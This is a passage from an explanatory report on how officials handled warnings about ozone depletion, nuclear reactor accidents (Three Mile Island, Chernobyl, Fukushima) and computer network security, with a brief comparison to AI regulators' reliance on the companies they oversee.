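In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs, but their demand was growing fast. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The protocol gave these countries ten extra years to comply. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive.

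China and India still stayed out of the treaty until the London meeting of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to switch to a different coolant, the fund can pay for it and for training the engineers. The fund also pays for a small ozone office in each government, which licenses imports and reports the country's consumption.

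The fund changed incentives as well as supplying capacity. China could probably have converted its own factories eventually, but it had little reason to pay for damage that other countries had mostly caused, and the fund removed that objection.

Governments later used the same institutions to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. By October 2026 the fund had approved plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all countries have met their first targets.

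### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, leaves the atmosphere at a fairly predictable rate, so scientists can use its concentration to work out how much people are still emitting. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production.

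That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and set up new testing laboratories. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level.

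China had accepted the ban and taken the fund's money to close its CFC plants, so disbelief in Beijing is unlikely to have caused the violation. Weak local enforcement and the manufacturers' profits are better explanations. The government stopped most of the violation within about a year of outsiders publishing the evidence, which suggests that it had lacked information or motivation more than power. Detection had taken longer, and the stations could not locate the rest of the increase because they cover only part of the world. Coverage is now getting worse. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

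### Is the ozone layer recovering?

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

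The ozone hole's size in any one year depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), it would have been even larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000, and long-term recovery remains on track.

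An exemption in the treaty may slow that recovery. It lets manufacturers keep using ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are holding recovery back. These emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

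### The four questions

1. **Who received the warning, and when?** Molina and Rowland published it in 1974, and Congress was holding hearings within about a year. European governments had it too. Nobody warned of the Antarctic hole, because no model predicted it.

2. **What did they believe?** American officials took the danger seriously in the late 1970s, doubted it in the early 1980s and were divided in 1987. British and French leaders said the theory was unproven, a view that suited their chemical companies.

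3. **What could they have done?** Europe could have banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, as the United States did, at modest cost. Refrigeration was harder because no affordable substitute was on sale, but an earlier deadline would probably have produced one sooner. Many poorer countries needed outside money and technical help.

4. **What changed just before they acted?** The aerosol ban followed a fall in consumer demand, and the diplomacy of 1983 followed a new head of the EPA. Before the Montreal Protocol, the hole, a major scientific assessment, DuPont's change of position and the cost-benefit study all arrived within about two years, so their effects are hard to separate. For China and India, the change was that someone else agreed to pay.

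## Did nuclear regulators disbelieve the accidents that happened?

Most countries with nuclear power have a regulator whose main job is to prevent accidents. These regulators already had engineers, inspectors and, on paper, the power to shut a plant down, whereas the officials who first heard about CFCs had to build a policy from nothing. At least a year before each of the three best-known reactor accidents, someone had described the weakness in writing.

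### Three Mile Island, 1979

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts unless water keeps flowing over it. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. A rising water level in one vessel misled them into thinking the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core lost its water, overheated and partly melted, though very little radioactive iodine escaped.

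Something similar had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A valve of the same kind stuck open, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, traced what became of the lesson:

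- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote 13 months before the accident that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". The company sent its customers no new instructions.
- An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. The NRC did not tell the utilities.
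- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply.
- An NRC inspector raised the matter inside the agency for about five months without result, then went directly to two of its commissioners. They met him a week before the accident.

The NRC's leaders can hardly have disbelieved the warning, because it took so long to reach them. The agency collected many incident reports but had no system for studying them, which congressional auditors had criticised in 1978. Its bulletin on Davis-Besse listed the event as a valve malfunction and left out the operators' mistake.

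The Kemeny Commission thought that behind these organisational failures lay a belief that the plants were safe enough, which "grew into a conviction" after years without evidence of harm to the public. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset". Engineers had studied the sudden rupture of a huge pipe in detail and assumed they didn't need to worry much about smaller leaks.

A federal study had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do the same damage, but the NRC made no systematic use of it. The Kemeny Commission judged from the study's figures that the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor-years it had already accumulated. With 72 reactors operating, a rate of one in 400 reactor-years means an accident about every five and a half years.

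A shortage of money doesn't explain the inaction, because the remedy was a letter telling operators to leave the emergency cooling on, an instruction the NRC sent immediately after the accident. The agency was less sure about other parts of the procedure. In April 1979 it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep their main coolant pumps running in such an emergency, and in July it told them to switch the pumps off. So it did lack knowledge, mainly because it had thought small leaks didn't need much study.

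Financial incentives made this worse because manufacturers and utilities had reason not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules. The Kemeny Commission found that industry opposition had delayed a 1975 proposal for better instruments to monitor accidents.

### Chernobyl, 1986

In the Soviet Union, warnings about the design of the Chernobyl reactor reached the people who could have changed it. The reactor was an RBMK, a large Soviet design with two dangerous properties. First, when its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, which produced more steam. Second, the control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, had graphite sections attached to their lower ends. When a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there briefly sped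 up. The emergency stop could therefore raise the reactor's power before lowering it, which engineers call a positive scram.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing a turbine with almost all the reactor's control rods withdrawn. At 1:23:40 a.m. they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a runaway increase in power, and the reactor was soon destroyed.

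At a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that August, Soviet delegates blamed the operators for breaking the rules, and the agency's safety advisers found this plausible. Their later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. It describes three earlier signs of trouble.

| Year | Plant | What happened | Who learned of it |
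|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Leningrad | An accident released radioactivity | A ministry commission saw that the design was at fault, but plant managers heard only about a defective fuel channel |
| 1982 | Chernobyl, Unit 1 | Fuel failed | Led at most to very limited changes |
| 1983 | Ignalina, and Chernobyl's own Unit 4 | Start-up tests revealed the positive scram | The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes |

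The chief designer never made those changes. He had also said he would stop operators from withdrawing rods completely, but no such limit followed. According to INSAG-7, "apparently the matter was forgotten".

The designers disbelieved only part of the risk. They had measured the positive scram and accepted that it was real, but the widespread view was that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur. A Soviet inquiry led by Nikolai Shteynberg, whose report is reprinted in INSAG-7, assumed that the designers had never calculated how bad the consequences could be. In the model p × L × e > C, they put p close to zero and did not work out L.

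Lack of technical means is a poor explanation for the failure to fix the faults in Chernobyl's shutdown system before the accident. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced the main improvements, including 30 extra neutron absorbers in each core and a change to the limit switches that kept most rods at least 1.2 metres inside it. Resetting a switch costs very little. Shteynberg's inquiry also found that engineers had proposed remedies for all the shutdown system's main faults before the accident.

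The Soviet regulator's beliefs hardly mattered, because it was not independent and could not enforce its rules against the pressure to produce electricity. It mainly lacked authority, which the designers and their ministries held. They presumably had little wish to slow production or admit that a standard Soviet reactor broke the country's own safety regulations.

### What Fukushima's owner knew

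On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. About 50 minutes later a tsunami reached about 14 metres above sea level and flooded the site, which stood at 10 metres. The water destroyed emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes.

In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research office concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a type that causes large tsunamis, could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It estimated a chance of about 20% that one would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, had designed the plant's defences on the assumption that no such earthquake would occur off Fukushima.

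*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct what the company did next. Guidelines issued in 2006 required power companies to recheck whether their plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary applied the 2002 forecast and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's design assumed less than 6 metres. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study building a breakwater and a sea wall.

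On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, told the engineers to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast first. The design height would stay the same until the society finished. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that he "lost heart". His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time".

Other managers clearly doubted the figure. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second most senior manager in the department responsible, told prosecutors that preparing for such a wave had seemed unrealistic to him, and admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for thinking so. Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, thought that academics calling such a tsunami possible did not give engineers a basis for design, though he described himself as almost an amateur in the subject. The civil engineers, who did have expertise, had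 so much trouble getting a hearing that Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to their superiors in the smoking room.

Doubt about the tsunami risk could justify delaying a sea wall, but it could hardly justify doing nothing. By the end of 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known of an estimate that put the chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.2% over 20 years. Multiplying that by ¥13.3 trillion, the damages a Tokyo court later set for TEPCO's losses, gives an expected loss of about ¥27 billion. On those figures, a sea wall costing tens of billions of yen might not have been worth building. Watertight doors, sealed pipe openings and portable generators were much cheaper. If they cost ¥1 billion, they would have been worthwhile if they prevented 4% of the loss.

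### What the regulator did

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plant but belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Within days of the 2002 forecast, it asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami that such an earthquake would cause. According to an email that emerged in later litigation, the company's staff resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA gave way.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a seismologist on one of NISA's panels, asked why TEPCO's safety review did not account for the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had swept far inland on that coast. NISA accepted the interim review the following month. TEPCO did not give the agency the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

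NISA knew enough to act without that estimate. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions. TEPCO postponed its own deadline for finishing the safety recheck from June 2009 to January 2016, and NISA allowed the delay.

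The Diet commission called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that regulators had told the power companies they did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA did not answer several requests for the papers, so the commission had to use its legal powers to get them.

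TEPCO's motives are easier to identify than NISA's. New rules could interrupt its reactor operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. It was still protecting those interests in the days before the tsunami. Okuyama reports that on 3 March 2011, TEPCO and other power companies met officials who were preparing a new edition of the earthquake forecast. TEPCO asked them to change wording that implied tsunamis like the one in 869 had happened repeatedly. A draft dated 8 March added that there was not enough data to tell whether they had.

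### Collusion, complacency or bad luck?

In the IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima, Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that a major factor was the general assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that such an accident was inconceivable. Operators shared this assumption, and neither regulators nor the government questioned it. On this account, officials sincerely believed the plants were safe, whereas the Diet commission thought they knew of the danger and ignored it.

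The Diet commission has stronger evidence about NISA than the IAEA does. NISA told companies to reconsider their tsunami assumptions, but kept no records of this and published nothing. If it had thought the danger imaginary, it would have had less reason to hide what it told them. The IAEA is an organisation of governments, including Japan's, that promotes nuclear power, and its head at the time, Amano, was a former Japanese diplomat, so it was easier for the IAEA to blame an assumption than people.

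The two accounts partly agree. The Diet commission thought regulators were reluctant to write new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. Officials who have told the public for decades that the plants are safe have a strong reason to keep believing it.

Japanese courts have been more lenient towards TEPCO's executives than either inquiry was towards the company. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 2022 judgment that ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. In both cases the judges decided that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough for the executives to have foreseen the tsunami. In 2003 the forecasters had rated their confidence in parts of it as fairly low.

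These rulings make it harder to argue that the executives knew a disaster was coming. But the criminal case was about whether the forecast was strong enough to oblige them to shut the plant down until its defences were ready. A weaker forecast can still justify a smaller precaution, such as waterproof doors.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

The Onagawa plant, owned by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. The site was 14.8 metres above sea level before the earthquake and about a metre lower afterwards. Its reactors shut down safely. The company had chosen the height around 1970 because a former vice president, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on a large margin above the tsunami of about 3 metres that it expected.

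NISA regulated both Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, so its weakness can't fully explain the Fukushima accident. But Onagawa is an imperfect comparison, because Tohoku Electric chose the plant's elevation decades before NISA existed, on a coast where tsunamis had killed thousands of people in 1896 and 1933, and the plant had less than a metre to spare. *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency* (Kobayashi, 2026) describes the outcome at Onagawa and at TEPCO's nearby Fukushima Daini plant as "a victory for information sharing and logistics". Onagawa's staff also had the advantage of a mostly dry site.

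Tokai Daini, further south, is a closer match. TEPCO was a part-owner of Japan Atomic Power, which owned the plant, and Takao discussed the 2002 forecast with that company's staff in July 2008. By September 2009 Japan Atomic Power had fitted waterproof doors and other barriers for ¥33 million, or roughly $350,000. The tsunami was lower there and did not test the doors. Even so, TEPCO could have taken a similarly cheap precaution, since it had much the same evidence in the same months and was under the same regulator.

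These two plants are also evidence against a cultural explanation. The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience, in an introduction that Scientific American described as "curiously abstract". But Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power, which ran the two plants, were also Japanese companies, and American and Soviet officials had neglected warnings too.

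### Why capture blurs the line

The Diet commission thought Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had come to serve the industry it oversaw because it lacked expertise, a problem known as regulatory capture. NISA judged tsunami heights by a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had been improperly involved in developing it, and NISA adopted it without checking that it was valid.

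A regulator that relies on the operator for information comes to share the operator's beliefs. Its officials may sincerely say that a plant is safe, because everything they have read about it came from its owner. Investigators will find disbelief if they interview these officials, and a lack of capacity if they count the agency's tsunami experts. If the agency belongs to a ministry that wants more reactors, incentives will also look like the cause.

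In 1979 the NRC had a milder form of the problem. The Kemeny Commission found that the agency's main inspector for Three Mile Island completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

The usual remedies, more staff and better evidence, work badly on a captured regulator. Extra staff may not help if they come from the industry and hope to return to it, which is why the Diet commission wanted a strict "no-return rule". Evidence of danger may never reach the regulator, because the operator sees it first and can withhold it, as TEPCO did with the 15.7-metre estimate. The regulator needs its own experts and data. AI regulators often lack these too, and get much of their information from the companies they oversee.

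### What the accidents changed

*Three Mile Island* (2019), by a historian who worked for the NRC, calls the 1979 accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences until 1980. Within months it set up an office to study operating data, and then it tightened operator training. Before the end of 1979 the utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still exists.

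The data office lasted only until 1999, when the NRC abolished it and divided its work among other departments. In 2002, 23 years after Three Mile Island, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had again given a company the benefit of the doubt at this plant, by letting it postpone an inspection. According to the agency's inspector general, the NRC did so largely to spare the owner the expense.

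The technical changes after Chernobyl have lasted better. Seven RBMK reactors still operate in Russia, with redesigned control rods and a faster shutdown system. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a treaty on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an account from the industry's trade body, credits the accident with major changes in safety culture and East-West cooperation.

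Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, in September 2012, 18 months after the tsunami, and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Before then, the prime minister restarted a reactor at Ohi because of worries about electricity supply. New standards in July 2013 required existing and new plants to take precautions against severe accidents, and most reactors stayed shut for years.

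The new authority has sometimes been firm. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath, the first time it had refused a restart. But it still relies on data from the companies. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it may have manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The authority had broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimates, and learned of the problem from an outside tip.

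The United States is loosening its nuclear regulation. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In the order, he accused the agency of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of caution. He also told the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The Kemeny Commission had described this committee as the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

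One argument for simpler rules comes from the Kemeny Commission, which warned that regulations can become so voluminous and complex that they harm safety, because companies concentrate on complying with them. But the order also directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. Congress created the agency in 1974 partly to separate regulation from promotion, and mixing the two again makes regulatory capture more likely.

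### The four questions

All three governments acted only after their accidents, which changed beliefs, budgets and politics at the same time. The Soviet response is the most informative because the engineers already had most of the remedies and announced them within weeks.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the warning, and when? | The manufacturer and junior NRC staff, by early 1978; two commissioners, a week before | Designers and ministries, from 1976; plant staff learned only part of it | TEPCO and NISA, in 2002; only TEPCO had the 15.7-metre estimate before March 2011 |
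| What did they believe? | Small leaks mattered less than large ones | The fault was real, but the conditions for it would not arise | TEPCO's engineers believed the forecast and its managers doubted it; NISA knew the plant was vulnerable |
| What could they have done? | Told operators to leave the emergency cooling on | Limited how far operators could withdraw the rods | Waterproofed the buildings; a sea wall alone might have failed |
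| What changed just before they acted? | The accident; the NRC sent new instructions at once | The accident; the main fixes came within six weeks | The accident; a new regulator took 18 months |

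## Why did decades of official warnings about computer networks change so little?

Between 1970 and the early 2000s, engineers, commissions and hackers repeatedly told the US government that outsiders could break into the computers it relied on. Unlike many warnings about nuclear reactors, which stalled below the people who could act on them, these warnings reached American presidents, some of whom had asked for them. Senior officials mostly agreed with the warnings, but the computers stayed easy to break into.

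### From the Ware report to *WarGames*

In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was planning the network that grew into the internet, set up a task force on protecting classified files in shared computers. Willis Ware, an engineer at the research institute RAND, led it. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), told the Pentagon's research directorate that nobody yet knew how to make such a system secure if some of its users lacked security clearances.

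Few people outside the defence world could read the report. The Defense Science Board, which oversaw the task force, controlled its circulation even though everything in it could be found in a good technical library. The board worried that readers would mistake the report for official policy. The report stayed classified for nine years, but Ware (2000) later credited it with starting computer security work in the Defense Department.

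Ware (1970) also warned in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* that companies running data banks for profit might neither know nor care how clients used people's personal files. He thought regulation might be necessary and wanted safeguards in place before data banks became common.

The next important warning began with *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. On 8 June 1983 President Ronald Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting while his defence experts suppressed smirks, according to MEL Magazine. Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

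Reagan signed a classified directive in September 1984, fifteen months after his question. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking. According to Kaplan (2016), the directive put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of securing government, business and personal networks. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and civil libertarian, objected to giving a spy agency that role at home and got Congress to override it.

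The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a civilian agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal computers. But the experts worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the civilian agency had only a small fraction of the NSA's staff and money for the work.

### From the Morris worm to the Senate

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose father was a senior NSA scientist, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread by guessing weak passwords and exploiting faults in common software. By one rough estimate it disrupted 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those on the internet.

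Within weeks ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, paid for the first emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of break-ins and told people how to fix the faults, but it couldn't make anyone install the fixes. It received 132 reports in 1989 and more than 21,000 in 2000, partly because the internet had grown.

DARPA also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a broader study. The council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned officials and industry that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. Its committee proposed common security principles and a new private foundation to promote them and evaluate products, but nobody created the foundation. When the council reviewed its earlier advice in 2002, it found that most still applied.

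The 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver had a narrower audience, the military's senior commanders. A few dozen NSA staff posed as hackers working for North Korea, used only tools that anyone could obtain, and got deep into Pentagon networks within days. They also simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines. In February 1998, two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice broke into military computers through a flaw that already had a fix. The Pentagon did not put a single task force in charge of defending its networks until that December.

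President Bill Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure, led by the retired general Robert Marsh, reported in October 1997. It found no sign of an imminent crippling attack, but thought the country was becoming more vulnerable. It recommended doubling federal spending on infrastructure protection research to $500 million and working closely with the companies that owned most of the infrastructure. Clinton responded in May 1998 with a directive to protect that infrastructure within five years. He relied on companies to share information voluntarily and told officials to avoid new regulation where they could.

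In May 1998, three days before Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, seven members of the L0pht, a group of hackers from Boston, testified to a Senate committee under their online names. They said they could make the internet unusable in half an hour. They also complained that companies faced no penalty for selling insecure software. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, co-sponsored a law, passed in 2000, that required federal agencies to review their own security every year but placed no requirements on software companies.

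### What stopped officials who believed the warnings?

Disbelief explains little at the top of the government. Reagan and Clinton both issued directives on computer security, and the Pentagon commissioned much of the evidence. Officials further down were less convinced, and the NSA wanted the Eligible Receiver exercise partly to alarm commanders who did not take the threat seriously.

They were doubtful partly because victims seldom noticed attacks. In 1996 congressional auditors reported that a defence agency had carried out about 38,000 test attacks on military computers, of which about 24,700 succeeded. Staff detected 988 of the successful attacks and reported 267, so the people responsible for dealing with attacks heard about roughly one in 93. Poor detection made the danger look smaller than it was, as it did with COVID-19 testing in February 2020.

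The doubters also had a case, because the catastrophic attack on American infrastructure that several of these warnings described has not happened. Most of the harm since has come from theft, spying and extortion.

For private networks, the main obstacle was that the government had no general power to set security standards for software or for most of the companies that used it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the RAND researcher Vermeer (2024) argues that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. A handful of firms made CFCs in factories that inspectors could visit, whereas anyone with a computer could write software.

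But Congress could have made companies liable for gross carelessness, or set standards for electricity firms and telephone networks. It chose not to, at a time when the internet industry was growing very fast and both parties wanted that growth to continue. The lack of authority was therefore partly a result of incentives.

Without a law requiring it, companies had little incentive to fix their products. Suppose a software maker can spend $1 million to remove a fault that would otherwise cost its customers $5 million. Removing the fault is worthwhile for society, but if the maker would bear only a tenth of the loss, through complaints and lost sales, spending $1 million would save it only $500,000. It will ship the product with the fault, especially if a rival might ship first.

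Microsoft's behaviour supports this explanation. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers running Microsoft software, a month after the company had issued a fix. The worm exploited the same general kind of programming error that the Morris worm had used in one of its attacks. Another worm followed in September, and the consultancy Gartner advised badly affected businesses to consider switching to other web server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and look for faults. Microsoft had always had capable engineers, but the risk of losing customers had grown.

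The dispute over who should lead also hindered the government's response. In 1999 the White House proposed a system to monitor civilian agencies' networks for intruders. Privacy groups and members of Congress suspected it would be used for surveillance, and Congress did not fund the system. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA had the most expertise and was also a spy agency, but the civilian alternative never got comparable resources.

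The intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want some security to stay weak. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. The government allowed exports with 56-bit keys conditionally from the end of 1996 and generally from the end of 1998. In January 2000 it removed most limits on key length for mass-market software.

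Weak encryption explains only a small part of the failure. It made it easier to read other people's messages and steal their data, but Morris and the Eligible Receiver team got in through bad passwords and faulty software, which strong encryption would not have fixed.

None of these explanations fits the federal government's own computers very well, because agencies didn't need Congress's permission to change their passwords or install a fix.

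### The year 2000 bug

The same agencies did repair a different computer fault on time. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Benefit payments, payrolls and air traffic systems depended on calculations with dates.

Early warnings about the year 2000 bug had as little effect as those about security. The programmer Bob Bemer warned of it in print in 1971, but most agencies did little until the mid-1990s, when the work sped up. In February 1997 the White House budget office estimated the federal cost at $2.3 billion. The final figure was about $8.5 billion, including more than $3 billion in emergency funds that Congress approved in October 1998.

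Every quarter, the large agencies had to report how many of their most important systems, about 6,000 in all, were ready for the year 2000. About a fifth were ready in spring 1997, 92% by the government's target date of 31 March 1999, and almost all by December. Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman from California, gave each agency a letter grade and publicised the results. John Koskinen, a former budget official, coordinated the work from the White House. Congress also limited companies' liability for what they told each other about the problem.

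People disagree about whether the Year 2000 repair work was necessary. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries such as Italy and Russia that had spent much less. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money was wasted. Defenders of the work reply that the countries that spent less also depended less on old custom-built computer systems and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected.

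Some faults still occurred. The Pentagon had trouble processing spy satellite images for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Repairing the big benefit and payroll systems was probably necessary, but much of the checking of simple equipment probably wasn't. Either way, the agencies showed they could find money, set priorities and finish a huge technical job.

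Horn then tried the same method on computer security. He gave the government a D-minus in 2000 and an F in both 2001 and 2002, so public grades were not enough by themselves. A total lack of money does not explain the difference either, since Clinton asked for about $2 billion for infrastructure protection in 2001 alone.

Unlike network security, the year 2000 date fault had a deadline that no manager could postpone, and an organisation that ignored it would mostly harm itself. An agency was also finished once it had corrected its dates, whereas one that closed every known security hole could have new ones within days. In the model p × L × e > C, the year 2000 work had a high and lasting effectiveness (e), while security work had a lower one and agencies had to keep paying its cost (C). The comparison therefore rules out general incompetence as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the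 same effort would have secured the networks.

### The audit record

In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the year 2000 bug and information security on its list of high-risk problems. It took the bug off the list in 2001, but information security is still there. GAO expanded that category to include infrastructure in 2003 and personal data in 2015.

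GAO has made more than 4,400 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010. As of February 2026, agencies had not fully carried out more than 730 of them, or about one in six, and GAO considered 48 of those urgent enough to need attention from department heads. GAO's *Government Performance* (2025) had put the backlog at 593 in December. The total changes as auditors add to it. For example, two GAO reports published on 18 and 19 November 2026 contained 45 open recommendations.

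Agencies carry out most of the recommendations auditors make. GAO (2026) reports that State Department officials acted right away on many of the hundreds of recommendations from one review. The record is worse for recommendations in public reports alone; GAO found that 567 of 1,610 were still outstanding in May 2024. Recommendations vary greatly in importance, so the count is only a rough guide to how secure the government is. GAO had repeatedly warned about risks like the one behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted petrol deliveries across much of the Southeast.

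### Staffing at CISA

In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to protect civilian federal networks and help companies protect theirs. CISA can order most civilian agencies to fix security flaws, but it mainly advises private firms. A 2022 law required it to write a regulation making infrastructure companies report serious attacks, which it was still finalising in September 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

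CISA had 3,387 employees before President Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025 and 2,389 by mid-December, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). By June 2026 it had about 2,200. CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026) reports that Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that month that the agency should ideally have 2,800. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. If they all join and nobody else leaves, CISA will still be more than a quarter smaller than it was before the inauguration.

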